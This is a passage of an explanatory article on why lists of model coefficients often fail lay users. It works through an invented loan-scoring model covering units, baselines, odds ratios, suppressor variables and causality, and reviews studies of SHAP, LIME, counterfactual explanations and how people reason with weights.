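# Why model coefficients often fail to help lay users, and what counterfactuals and other context add

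## What is a model coefficient, and what is a lay user supposed to do with it?

A coefficient, or weight, is the number by which a statistical model multiplies one of its inputs. Lenders use such models to score loan applications, and doctors use them to estimate a patient's risk from a few signs. Because such a model is only a short list of numbers, its owner can print it in full, and owners and researchers often present this as transparency. Most of the people who see the list are lay users, who have no training in statistics or machine learning and either decide with a model's help or are the subject of its decisions. Even a complete list can be of little use to them. Researchers have therefore run experiments to test what people can do with a list of weights, and whether other information helps more, such as a sentence stating what would have got an applicant approved.

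### A loan model

A model's inputs are called features, and for a loan they might be income and the number of missed payments. A linear model multiplies each feature by its coefficient and adds the results to a fixed number called the intercept, which is the total when every feature is zero. If the model predicts a quantity, such as the price of an apartment, this total is the prediction. For a yes-or-no decision, the total is a score, and the decision changes at a particular score called the threshold.

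Take an invented lender that uses four features:

score = −1 + 0.04 × income − 0.8 × missed payments + 0.1 × years in current job − 0.02 × card balance

Income is in thousands of dollars a year, and the card balance is a percentage of the card's limit. The lender approves any application that scores 0 or above. One applicant earns $45,000, has missed one payment, has spent two years in the job and carries a balance of 60 percent. This applicant scores −1, so the lender refuses the loan.

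| Feature | Coefficient | Applicant's value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousand dollars a year) | +0.04 | 45 | +1.8 |
| Missed payments | −0.8 | 1 | −0.8 |
| Years in current job | +0.1 | 2 | +0.2 |
| Card balance (percent of limit) | −0.02 | 60 | −1.2 |
| Intercept | | | −1.0 |
| **Score** | | | **−1.0** |

This is a logistic model, so the score corresponds to a probability, here that the applicant will repay. If that probability is p, the odds of repayment are p / (1 − p), and the score is the natural logarithm of those odds, or log-odds. The formula p = 1 / (1 + e^−score) turns a score back into a probability, so a score of −1 becomes 0.27 and a score of 0 becomes 0.5. With a threshold of zero, this lender approves anyone at least as likely to repay as not. (A real lender would want much better odds, but zero keeps the arithmetic simple.) A coefficient in a logistic model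 is the change in log-odds for each extra unit of the feature, and most people have never had reason to think about log-odds.

The coefficients are the same for every applicant, but a contribution is the coefficient times the feature's value, so it depends on the applicant. With the same coefficient of −0.02, an applicant with a card balance of 5 percent would lose only 0.1 points. The two columns can also rank the features differently. Card balance has the smallest coefficient in the model, but it lowers the score of the applicant in the table more than any other feature.

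A contribution can be measured from the average instead of from zero. If the average applicant earns 60 thousand dollars, the contribution of a 45 thousand dollar income is 0.04 × (45 − 60) = −0.6, which counts against the applicant. Measured from zero, the same income adds 1.8. Both figures are correct, but they are hard to interpret without knowing the baseline.

### Similar numbers from complex models

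Many models are not linear and have no short list of coefficients. Feature attribution methods, such as SHAP and LIME, produce a list that resembles one by giving each feature a number for its contribution to a single prediction.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP. The method starts from the model's average output, brings in the case's feature values one at a time, and records how much each one changes the expected output. The size of a change can depend on the order, so SHAP averages over every possible order. The resulting numbers plus the average output equal the model's output for the case. For a linear model with independent features, each feature's number is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, as calculated above for income.

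Lundberg and Lee also proved that only one set of numbers, the Shapley values of game theory, meets three conditions: the numbers add up to the output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's number never falls when a change to the model leaves its effect the same or larger. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that this holds only for a fixed value function, the rule that assigns the model an output when only some of the features are known. Two analysts who choose different rules can get different SHAP numbers for the same applicant and model.

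*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which approximates a complex model's behavior around a single case with a small linear model. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, runs the complex model on each, and fits the linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original and limiting the number of features. The user sees the linear model's coefficients. In one of the paper's examples, a model predicts flu, and the display lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

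A linear model's coefficients, SHAP values and LIME coefficients can all look like the same bar chart. But the linear model's coefficients are the entire model, while SHAP values summarize one prediction and LIME coefficients approximate the model near one case.

*Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) defines a counterfactual explanation, which includes no weights, as a statement that the model gave its result because certain features had certain values, and that other values, with everything else unchanged, would have led to a different result. For example, the loan applicant would have been approved with an income of $70,000 instead of $45,000.

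### What people have to do with the numbers

A loan officer and a refused applicant may need different things from the same table. Wachter and colleagues list three aims for a person affected by a decision: to understand it, to contest it, and to learn what would bring a better result next time. Someone who uses the model as an adviser mainly needs to know when to believe it. Researchers have turned these needs into four experimental tasks.

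The simplest task to test is predicting the model's output. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) calls this forward simulation. A person sees an explanation and a case, then predicts what the model will output, whether or not that output is right. With the loan table, this means filling in the last column and adding it up. When the output is a yes or a no, experimenters measure the share of correct predictions. When it is a quantity, they measure the gap between the person's guess and the model's figure, which *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) calls the simulation error.

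Deciding with the model's advice is a different task, because the person has to give their own answer. In their experiments on apartment prices, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recorded how far each person's final price was from the model's (the deviation) and from the true selling price (the prediction error). They also measured weight of advice by having people estimate a price before and after seeing the model's. Weight of advice is the fraction of the gap between the first estimate and the model's price that the person closes with the second, so 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. Deviation and weight of advice both measure reliance, which is how far a person follows the model, and more reliance is not always better. Reliance is appropriate when people follow the model where it is right and override it where it is wrong.

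Testing whether people spot the model's mistakes requires cases where the model is badly wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used apartments with odd layouts, such as three bathrooms in 726 square feet, for which the model's price was much too high. They counted a large deviation from the model's price as a success on these apartments, though on ordinary ones it would have counted as a failure to take good advice. They note that a person can correct the price without knowing why the model went wrong.

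The refused applicant wants recourse, meaning something they can do to get a different decision next time. Experiments approximate this with counterfactual simulation, also a term from Doshi-Velez and Kim, in which a person sees a case and the model's output and has to find a change that produces a different output. In *Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), participants altered one feature with a slider, and the study counted how often the model's output flipped. This test leaves out much of the real problem, because a participant can add $25,000 to an income by moving the slider, and the score doesn't reflect whether the applicant could earn it.

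Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at the other, partly because a forward simulation test makes people study the explanation, while in a real decision they can ignore it. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared the two. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged, with 75 percent accuracy, whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. In one experiment they guessed the AI's answer, and in the other they made the judgement themselves with its help. The AI explained itself either by listing the ingredients it had recognized or by showing four similar plates. People guessing the AI's answer preferred and trusted the similar plates, while people making the decision preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, even though they caught more of the AI's errors with the similar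 plates. The guessing experiment therefore failed to predict which explanation people would trust when making a decision, and their preferences failed to predict which one would help them catch errors.

A year later, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found a similar result for coefficients. People who saw the weights of a two-feature model predicted its output better, but did not follow it significantly more closely when doing so would have helped them.

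The 2026 experiment by Rawshan and colleagues found a gap even between the two kinds of simulation. Its 340 participants worked with models that sorted wines or mushrooms into two types. On the wine data, people who had learned from weights predicted the output correctly in 72.3 percent of trials with the weights hidden, but their edits flipped it in only 43.6 percent. These percentages are not directly comparable, because guessing alone would score 50 percent on the first task and the second has no such baseline. Still, Rawshan and colleagues conclude that counterfactual tasks are harder, and they attribute this to the need to reason backwards. In the loan model, for example, predicting the output takes multiplication and addition, while reversing the refusal means finding the shortfall (1 point), choosing a feature, and dividing the shortfall by that feature's coefficient. For income, this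 gives 1 / 0.04 = 25, or another 25 thousand dollars.

To spot a model's mistakes, a user needs knowledge that no list of coefficients contains. Someone who can reproduce the model's arithmetic perfectly will also overprice a 726-square-foot apartment with three bathrooms, unless they notice that three bathrooms is a lot for that size.

### Why people expected visible coefficients to help

The expectation was reasonable. Lundberg and Lee, whose method is designed to explain complex models, wrote that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". The refused applicant can redo the lender's sum by hand. If the missed payment on file never happened, the applicant can point out the error, and can also see that removing it raises the score only to −0.2, which is still too low for approval.

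Rudin (2018) makes the fullest case for transparent models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues that an approximation of a complex model must be wrong somewhere, because otherwise it could replace the model. A transparent model needs no approximation, and its faults are easier to find. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. It draws on more than 130 factors, so if clerks mistype 1 percent of the entries, more than half of the forms will contain an error. It also leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. A judge would see that omission at once in a transparent model, but may not know about it in COMPAS. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model of three if-then rules using age, sex and prior offences was about as accurate as COMPAS. Rudin also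 points to the scoring systems that physicians have long used, which give each risk factor a few points and are therefore linear models with whole-number coefficients.

She also argued that models can often be transparent without sacrificing performance, because simple and complex models frequently perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful features. Later benchmarks only partly support this. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods, but no black boxes, on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no outcomes, the ranking of methods was not stable, and no other interpretable method consistently beat logistic regression. For quantities, the ranking was clear, and methods more flexible than linear regression performed best.

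A lender who chooses a linear or logistic model for its transparency now usually gives up some accuracy compared with a black box, though the amount depends on the data. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) tested 33 methods on 14 sets of loan data. Their main measure, AUC, is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter, so guessing scores 0.5. With only 750 loans to learn from, logistic regression reached 0.673, almost level with CatBoost, a strong method that combines many decision trees, at 0.677. TabPFN-3, a neural network pretrained on large numbers of other tables, reached 0.700. In a separate test on six larger datasets, with a default rate of 15 percent, the figures were 0.716, 0.770 and 0.783, in the same order. Logistic regression predicted the overall default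 rate more accurately than TabPFN-3, with an average prediction off by only 0.08 percentage points, while TabPFN-3 understated defaults by 1.42 points. Baesens and colleagues still describe linear and logistic models as important references for regulators and the industry.

People can't check the arithmetic of every linear model. Zachary Lipton points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that nobody can work through a linear model with a great many features, and that when the features are heavily engineered, the weights apply to quantities with no plain meaning. Ribeiro and colleagues also thought it unreasonable to expect any user to follow hundreds of weights, but supposed that laypeople might be comfortable with a few. The loan model has only four features, all familiar, so it is about as favourable a test of that supposition as there could be.

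## Why does a coefficient say little on its own?

To interpret a coefficient in the loan model, a reader needs to know how large the feature's unit is, how much applicants differ on that feature, whom to compare this applicant with, and how much a one-point change in the score matters. A list of coefficients contains none of this, but the lender could supply all of it. The lender would have more trouble explaining how the features relate to each other and whether any of them causes people to repay.

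### Units and spread

The lender counts income in thousands of dollars, which gives it a coefficient of 0.04. In dollars the coefficient would be 0.00004, and in hundreds of thousands of dollars it would be 4. All three versions of the model give an applicant the same score. But someone who compared the coefficients by size would conclude that income hardly matters in the second version and matters more than anything else in the third.

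Even a reader who knows the units can't rank the features by their coefficients, because one missed payment is a much larger difference between two applicants than a thousand dollars a year. Analysts usually standardize the coefficients by multiplying each one by its feature's standard deviation, a measure of how far applicants typically are from the average.

| Feature | Coefficient | Standard deviation | Coefficient per standard deviation |
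|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousand dollars a year) | +0.04 | 25 | +1.0 |
| Missed payments | −0.8 | 1 | −0.8 |
| Years in current job | +0.1 | 5 | +0.5 |
| Card balance (percent of limit) | −0.02 | 25 | −0.5 |

Income had the second-smallest coefficient and now has the largest, while card balance has drawn level with years in the job.

Standardized coefficients depend on who is in the data. If the lender opened a branch in a town where incomes had a standard deviation of only 10 thousand dollars, the standardized coefficient for income there would be 0.4. Income would drop from first place to last, even though the lender's scoring formula hadn't changed.

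Standardizing also makes rare features look unimportant. Suppose the lender adds a fifth feature, a past bankruptcy, which takes 3 points off the score and applies to one applicant in 100. The standard deviation of this yes-or-no feature is about 0.1, so its standardized coefficient is about −0.3, the smallest of the five in magnitude. But an applicant with a bankruptcy would need another $75,000 of income to make up for it.

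### The baseline

The baseline for a contribution can be the average of any group, not only of all applicants. Suppose the average applicant earns $60,000, has missed 0.5 payments, has spent 6 years in the job and carries a balance of 30 percent, which gives a score of +1. First-time applicants, who are mostly younger, earn $40,000 on average, have missed no payments, have spent 1 year in the job and carry a balance of 50 percent, which gives a score of −0.3. The table shows the refused applicant's contributions measured from zero and from each group's average.

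| | From zero | From the average applicant | From the average first-time applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score | −1.0 | +1.0 | −0.3 |
| Income | +1.8 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| Missed payments | −0.8 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Years in current job | +0.2 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| Card balance | −1.2 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| **Final score** | **−1.0** | **−1.0** | **−1.0** |

Compared with the average applicant, this one does worse on all four features, and income and card balance count most against them. Compared with first-time applicants, the same income is a small advantage, and the missed payment more than accounts for the difference. Readers can use the columns to answer different questions, such as why this person was refused when most people are not, or when other first-time applicants might not be.

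### Log-odds and odds ratios

The contributions are still in log-odds, and the same change in log-odds can produce very different changes in probability. Another 10 thousand dollars of income adds 0.4 to anyone's score. For the refused applicant, this raises the probability of repayment by about 8.5 percentage points, from 26.9 to 35.4 percent. For an applicant who already scores 3, it raises the probability by only 1.5 points, from 95.3 to 96.8 percent. The effect is greatest near 50 percent, where another thousand dollars adds about one percentage point (the coefficient divided by four), and it shrinks towards either end because a probability can't go below 0 or above 100 percent. The coefficient also doesn't show how far the score is from the threshold, so a reader can't tell whether an extra 0.4 would change the decision.

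Researchers often convert logistic coefficients into odds ratios by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of the coefficient. An extra 10 thousand dollars of income multiplies the odds of repayment by e^0.4 = 1.49. This multiplier is the same for everyone, unlike the change in probability. The refused applicant's odds rise from 0.37 to 0.55, and the stronger applicant's from about 20 to 30.

An odds ratio is easy to mistake for a risk ratio, which is one probability divided by another. The odds ratio for a missed payment is e^−0.8 = 0.45. One more missed payment would cut the stronger applicant's chance of repaying from 95 percent to 90 percent, but someone who read the odds ratio as a risk ratio would expect it to fall to 43 percent.

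Odds ratios and risk ratios are nearly equal when the outcome is rare, and they diverge as it becomes more common. *Effect size reporting among prominent health journals* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an odds ratio of 2, which could describe a rise from 0.5 to 1 percent, from 33 to 50 percent, or from 67 to 80 percent. The risk ratios are 2, 1.5 and 1.2. Most borrowers repay, so a lender who models repayment will usually get odds ratios far from the risk ratios. Modeling default with the same data will bring the two much closer.

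People with research training often make this mistake. A Dartmouth press release (1999) criticized the reporting of a study on which patients doctors refer for cardiac catheterization, a heart procedure. The odds ratio for black patients compared with white patients was 0.6, which sounds like a large gap, but the referral rates were 85 percent for black patients and 91 percent for white patients. Mavros, Alexiou and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding of Statistical Terms Routinely Used in Meta-Analyses*, asked 315 published biomedical researchers about a new drug whose odds ratio for curing an infection, compared with an old drug, was 0.61. Only 51 percent correctly answered that the new drug was less effective. The question tested only the direction of the effect, and it may have misled people who are used to outcomes such as death, where a ratio below 1 is good.

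The later study by Chu and colleagues sampled 400 published articles that used odds ratios, nearly all from 2010 to 2019, in four journals including *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Only 94 of the articles put the size of an effect into words, and 54 of those (57 percent) got it wrong, usually by treating an odds ratio as a risk ratio. One article said that households that had received information about chickens were "8.3 times more likely" to know about a vaccine. But 78 percent of the other households also knew about it, so the true risk ratio was about 1.24. Accuracy did not improve over the decade. *What's the Risk* (George, Stead and Ganti, 2020) cites two earlier reviews that found the same confusion in 26 percent of studies in obstetrics and gynecology and 23 percent of studies on obesity. The 54 articles with errors in Chu and colleagues' sample are a smaller share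 of the total, 14 percent, but most of the 400 never tried to interpret the size of an effect.

None of these studies tested laypeople, but laypeople are unlikely to do better. Careful wording may not help much. *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* discusses a subsidy for malaria tests with an odds ratio of 2.7. It warns that even if researchers correctly write "2.7 times the odds", journalists and other readers will naturally take it to mean 2.7 times as likely, when the risk ratio is only 1.45.

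A less well-known problem is that logistic coefficients depend on what else is in the model, even when the other features are unrelated to the one in question. Suppose that half of all applicants have savings, which add 2 points to their score, that the other half lose 2 points for having none, and that savings are unrelated to missed payments. Among applicants whose other features add up to 0 and who have missed no payments, 88 percent of those with savings repay and 12 percent of those without, an average of 50 percent. With one missed payment, the figures are 77 and 6 percent, an average of 41 percent. The missed payment lowers the score by 0.8 points in each group, but a lender who has no data on savings sees only the fall from 50 to 41 percent, which corresponds to a coefficient of about −0.35. Two lenders could therefore publish very different coefficients for missed payments without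 either having made a mistake. Chu and colleagues likewise warn against comparing odds ratios from models with different data or different features.

### Correlated features

A model can give a large weight to a feature that has no relationship at all with the outcome. Statisticians call this kind of feature a suppressor, and the standard example comes from brain imaging. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, imagine two sensors on a person's head. The first picks up the brain signal that the researcher wants, s, mixed with interference from the heartbeat, d. The second picks up only the heartbeat:

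x1 = s + d

x2 = d

The best model is x1 − x2, with weights 1 and −1, because the subtraction cancels the heartbeat and leaves exactly the brain signal, s. Someone who read the weights as importance would conclude that the second sensor has as much to do with the brain signal as the first, although the second sensor contains none of that signal. Haufe and colleagues worried that a surgeon might use a map of such weights to decide where to cut.

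A feature that looks useless on its own can even have the larger weight. In their second example, the first sensor alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition the model has to detect, and the second has 0.04. The best combination of the two reaches 0.92 and gives the second sensor twice the weight of the first.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the size of a suppressor's weight. Suppose the noise in the first feature and the noise in the second, the suppressor, have standard deviations s1 and s2 and correlation c. If the first feature has a weight of 1, the suppressor's weight is −c × s1 / s2. The model subtracts c × s1 / s2 for each unit of the suppressor because that is the best estimate of the accompanying noise in the first feature. With the paper's example variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and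 a correlation of 0.8, the suppressor's weight is −1.01, almost equal in size to the first feature's weight. With a correlation of 0.1, it is only −0.13. Suppressors are therefore a serious problem only when the features share a lot of noise or when the suppressor's units make s2 small.

The same thing can happen with a medical test. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe patients who eat breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. In their simulation, glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus some random noise. What a patient eats is unrelated to whether they have diabetes, which 15 percent of them do. With the noise level that Martin and Haufe chose, the best possible logistic model works out as:

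log-odds of diabetes = −43.7 + 0.4 × glucose − 0.16 × carbohydrate

The weight on breakfast is negative because the model uses the size of the breakfast to interpret the glucose reading. A reading of 125 on an empty stomach makes diabetes almost certain (99.8 percent), because a healthy patient would be at around 85. After 100 units of carbohydrate, a healthy patient would be at 125, so the same reading puts the probability of diabetes below 0.01 percent. A patient who sees only the negative weight could easily think that a big breakfast protects against diabetes. Martin and Haufe found that Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, also count a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes.

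Suppressors appear in real data too. *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) reports suppression effects in case studies on COMPAS data and on MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records. The paper studies additive models, which resemble linear ones but replace each straight-line effect with a curve. Slides on the same work (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) show a model of hospital deaths in which one feature affects the prediction but carries no information about mortality. Another feature carries some information, but the model uses it in the opposite direction.

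A reversed sign doesn't require strongly correlated features. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026), a linguistics paper, gives the formula for an ordinary linear regression with two standardized features. The coefficient of the weaker feature is

(r_weak − r_strong × r_12) / (1 − r_12²)

where r_weak and r_strong are the two features' correlations with the outcome, and r_12 is their correlation with each other. Suppose that repayment has a correlation of 0.5 with income and 0.1 with years in the job, and that the two features have a correlation of 0.3. The coefficient for years in the job is then (0.1 − 0.15) / 0.91 = −0.05. It is small, but an applicant who looked at the sign would conclude that the lender penalizes people for staying in a job, even though long-serving employees repay slightly more often. The usual check for overlapping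 features, the variance inflation factor, comes to 1.10 here, close to its minimum of 1. The paper points out that this check can't detect the problem, because it ignores how each feature relates to the outcome.

When two features carry exactly the same information, the weights are not unique. If the lender recorded monthly income as well as annual income, it could replace 0.04 × annual income with −0.04 × annual income + 0.96 × monthly income. Everyone's score would stay the same, but annual income would appear to count against applicants. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, describe several ways that different additive models can make identical predictions, and argue for caution in calling such models interpretable.

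It is debatable whether a weight on a feature means that the model "uses" it. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue that a weight on sex or race in a hiring model doesn't necessarily mean that the model bases its decisions on that attribute, because it may only be removing the attribute's influence from another feature. This seems right as a description of what the model has learned about job performance. But two candidates who differ only in that attribute would still get different scores, and a rejected candidate could reasonably say that the model used it. The weight alone doesn't show whether the attribute predicts performance or corrects another measurement since, as Haufe and colleagues point out, identical weights would mean something completely different if the features were independent.

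### Why a weight is not a causal effect

The income coefficient means that someone who earns 10 thousand dollars more than an otherwise identical applicant scores 0.4 points higher. The model was fitted to differences between people, not to changes in any one person's income, so it provides no evidence that a raise of 10 thousand dollars would make someone that much more likely to repay.

A feature can predict repayment without affecting it. People in stable industries may keep their jobs longer and also repay more reliably. If so, years in the job would get a positive coefficient even if staying in a job had no effect on repayment, and someone who stayed at a failing company would gain points despite having an insecure job. A feature can also be a symptom. A high card balance may be a sign of money trouble, and an applicant who borrows from a relative to clear the card will score better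 but be in as much trouble as before. Haufe and colleagues (2024) make the same point about medicine, where treating a symptom may change a model's prediction without affecting the disease.

Suppressors are an extreme case. Entering a larger breakfast on the form would lower the predicted risk of diabetes, even though eating more carbohydrate after the glucose test would not cure the disease.

An applicant who only wants a higher score can rely on the coefficients, because the formula determines the score. But the coefficients could badly mislead someone who wants to avoid defaulting, or a lender who wants to advise customers on how to become better borrowers.

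Changing one feature in real life often changes others that also affect the score. If the refused applicant moved to a job that paid $10,000 more, the higher income would add 0.4 points, but the years in the current job would drop from two to zero, which would subtract 0.2.

### What standardizing, centering and averaging can fix

Statisticians have long had remedies for many of these problems. Standardizing removes the dependence on units. Centering, which means measuring each feature from its average, gives every contribution a stated baseline and turns the intercept into the score of an average applicant. For log-odds, an analyst can calculate an average predictive effect, which is the average change in predicted probability over a group of people when one feature changes by a given amount and the others stay the same. If half the lender's applicants scored −1 and half scored 3, another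 10 thousand dollars of income would raise the probability of repayment by 5 percentage points on average. This is much easier to understand than a coefficient of 0.04 or an odds ratio of 1.49. Chu and colleagues consider such measures simpler to interpret, and *The odds are it's wrong* (2024) also recommends estimating probabilities instead of reporting only odds ratios.

A lender who publishes coefficients should probably make all of these improvements. But no applicant in the example would gain the average of 5 points, since half would gain 8.5 and the other half 1.5. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) studied a similar problem with SHAP values, which analysts often average over a whole dataset to rank the features. They interviewed ten machine learning developers in 2020, all of whom used such rankings, and some complained that the average underrates features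 that are rare but influential when present. In a second study, seven developers saw rankings based on several statistics and became less certain that they understood the model, because they had noticed complications that the single ranking had hidden.

None of the three remedies gets rid of suppressors. Centering doesn't change any of the weights. In the two-feature setup that Wilming and colleagues analyzed, standardizing keeps the suppressor's weight below that of the informative feature, but the weight can still be large. In the breakfast example, the standardized weights are about 8 for glucose and −4 for carbohydrate. Wilming and colleagues also showed that averaging doesn't help. In a partial dependence plot, which graphs a model's average output at each value of a feature, the suppressor's slope equals its original weight.

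In 2013, Haufe and colleagues proposed a different remedy, which is to report each feature's covariance with the model's output instead of its weight. Covariance measures how far the two rise and fall together, and the result is called an activation pattern. For the two sensors, the output is the pure brain signal, which is unrelated to the heartbeat, so the second sensor gets zero. Carbohydrate also gets zero in the breakfast model, because its direct effect on the output (−0.16 per unit) cancels its effect through glucose (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16). Some brain-imaging researchers now use this method instead of raw weights, as in *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*. Clark and colleagues extended it to additive models, and *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) extended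 it to explanations of single predictions by non-linear models.

But an activation pattern can't replace a weight for working out how to change the score. A feature with a weight of zero can have a large activation pattern because it is correlated with features the model uses, and an applicant who improved it would gain nothing. Martin and Haufe also object that looking at features one at a time misses those that matter only in combination. For example, if people had trouble repaying when exactly one of two conditions held, but not when both or neither did, each condition could look irrelevant by itself.

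Martin and Haufe's own method, cc-Shapley, considers the features together and still gives the breakfast no importance. It requires the analyst to specify which features cause which, and they argue that in general no method can recover this from the data alone. The causal order is obvious for breakfast and blood glucose, but a lender would have to know how income, job tenure, debt and missed payments affect one another, and would probably be guessing about much of it.

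## How do people without training read a list of weights?

Lay users must first decide whether an income weight of 0.04 is large or small, and psychologists have found that people are poor at judging an unfamiliar number by itself. Most lay users never reach the later questions about suppressors or causal order.

### Numbers without a reference point

Hsee (1996), in *The evaluability hypothesis*, demonstrated this with two imaginary second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only the first would pay $24 on average, and people who saw only the second would pay $20. But people who saw both would pay more for the one with 20,000 entries.

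According to Hsee's evaluability hypothesis, people who judge something by itself rely on the attributes that are easy to evaluate, even if others matter more. Hardly anyone knows how many entries a music dictionary should have, so 20,000 means little until people see it next to 10,000, whereas a torn cover is obviously bad without any comparison. Hsee (1998) found the same with dinnerware. When people saw only one set, they judged 24 intact pieces more favourably than a set with 31 intact pieces, including the same 24, and a few broken ones. The preference again reversed when they saw both sets. A 1999 review by Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein reports such reversals in many studies.

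None of these experiments used model weights, but the hypothesis suggests that lay readers will use the signs of the weights and neglect their sizes. The minus sign in front of the weight for missed payments is easy to evaluate, like the torn cover, but the 0.8 after it is harder to evaluate, like the number of entries.

A list puts the weights side by side, but this helps less than it did with the dictionaries, where both numbers were counts of entries. The weights in the loan model are in different units, so a reader who compares 0.8 with 0.04 could wrongly conclude that missed payments matter 20 times as much as income.

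### What people do with the weights

Before their main experiment, Rawshan and colleagues asked 24 undergraduates to think aloud while working with an AI that sorted either wines or mushrooms. Its answers were labeled "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that students couldn't rely on what they knew about good wine or poisonous mushrooms. The screen showed the value of each feature, such as alcohol or pH, and a black bar indicating whether that value was low or high compared with other cases. In some trials it also showed the weights and the intercept. A total above zero meant Type 2, and one below zero meant Type 1.

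Each student first predicted the AI's answers, with and without the weights in view, and saw the correct answer after each case. They then tried to flip the AI's answer by changing one feature, but were not told whether they had succeeded. Each student also did both tasks with a decision tree, a flowchart of questions such as whether alcohol is above 11 percent.

Some students used rough arithmetic to predict the answer from the weights. They multiplied weights by values, skipped the features that seemed to contribute little, and estimated whether the rest added up to more or less than zero. One student said the exact math was too complicated and that totals near zero were hard to judge.

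This shortcut can give the wrong answer for the refused loan applicant. Someone who considers only the two largest contributions, income (+1.8) and card balance (−1.2), gets +0.6 and predicts approval. They would have to remember the intercept of −1 to get the right answer.

Other students did no multiplication. They remembered whether each weight was positive or negative and looked at the bars to see which values were high. One saw a very high value for mushroom width, remembered that its weight was negative, and guessed Type 1.

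This method works well for the refused applicant, who does worse than average on all four features. The bars help because they give a reference point for each value, which the weights alone do not.

The method is less reliable when the features disagree. Suppose an applicant earns $70,000, has spent eight years in the job and has a card balance of 25 percent, but has missed five payments. Three features are better than average and only one is worse, but the score is −1.9. A user would have to learn how much missed payments count. Some students did learn a feature's importance from the feedback, including one who realized that sulphates "contributed to Type 2 more than I thought".

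Students who could see the weights often worked backwards to flip an answer. They estimated the total, chose the feature with the largest weight, and divided the total by that weight. One student needed to remove about 290 points, divided that by the weight of 90 for mushroom height, and got "3 point something". Students did not manage this calculation when the weights were hidden. Some instead picked a feature they remembered as important and adjusted its value until they thought the answer would change. Others repeated a change from an earlier trial, which takes little effort but may not work for a different case.

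Rawshan and colleagues then built a computer simulation of these users, with a formula for each strategy. In the table, w is a weight, x is a feature's value, and v is a person's vague impression of a weight.

| Strategy | Task | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Rough calculation | Predict | Sign of the sum of w × x, over the features the person considers |
| Signs and bars | Predict | Sign of the sum of v × x, over the features the person considers |
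| Working backwards | Flip | Change in x = −(sum of all w × x) / w of the chosen feature |
| Working backwards from impressions | Flip | Change in x = −(sum of all v × x) / v of the chosen feature |
| Repeating an earlier change | Flip | Change in x = a change recalled from memory |

The sums include the intercept, and when working backwards the simulated user adds a small margin to make sure the result crosses the threshold. Each impression v is a random draw from a normal distribution that starts with a mean of +1 or −1, depending on the weight's sign, and a standard deviation of 1, so the simulated user begins knowing only the signs. Each time the simulated user sees a correct answer, the mean moves in proportion to the prediction's error and the standard deviation shrinks.

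For both prediction strategies, the simulation also measures how clear the evidence is:

clarity = |sum of contributions| / sum of |contributions|

Clarity is 1 when all the contributions point the same way and 0 when they cancel out. For the refused applicant it is 1 / (1.8 + 0.8 + 0.2 + 1.2 + 1) = 0.2, counting the intercept as a contribution. Low clarity makes the simulated user slower and more likely to be wrong.

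A person is more likely to recall an earlier change that they have used often and recently. The simulation gives each memory an activation of ln(sum of 1/√t), where t is the time since each use, then subtracts a penalty for mismatches and adds random noise. A use 10 seconds ago adds twice as much to the sum as one 40 seconds ago.

When a simulated user works backwards, the chance of choosing a feature is proportional to the size of its weight. In the loan model, the user chooses missed payments 83 percent of the time and income only 4 percent. This strategy fails because it ignores the units. Missed payments is the only one of the four features that cannot reverse the refusal, since that would take 1.25 fewer missed payments and the applicant has missed only one. An extra $25,000 of income, ten more years in the job, or a card balance of 10 percent instead of 60 would each reverse it.

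### How well the strategies worked

For the main experiment, Rawshan and colleagues recruited people online and excluded 300 who failed a comprehension check, which left 340. In the check for weights, people had to say, for example, whether the weights change from case to case (they don't) and whether a positive total means Type 2 (it does). Some of the 300 may not have been paying attention, and others failed a question about the decision tree instead. Still, nearly half of those who started failed basic questions about the display just after reading a tutorial, so the results describe the more capable or careful half.

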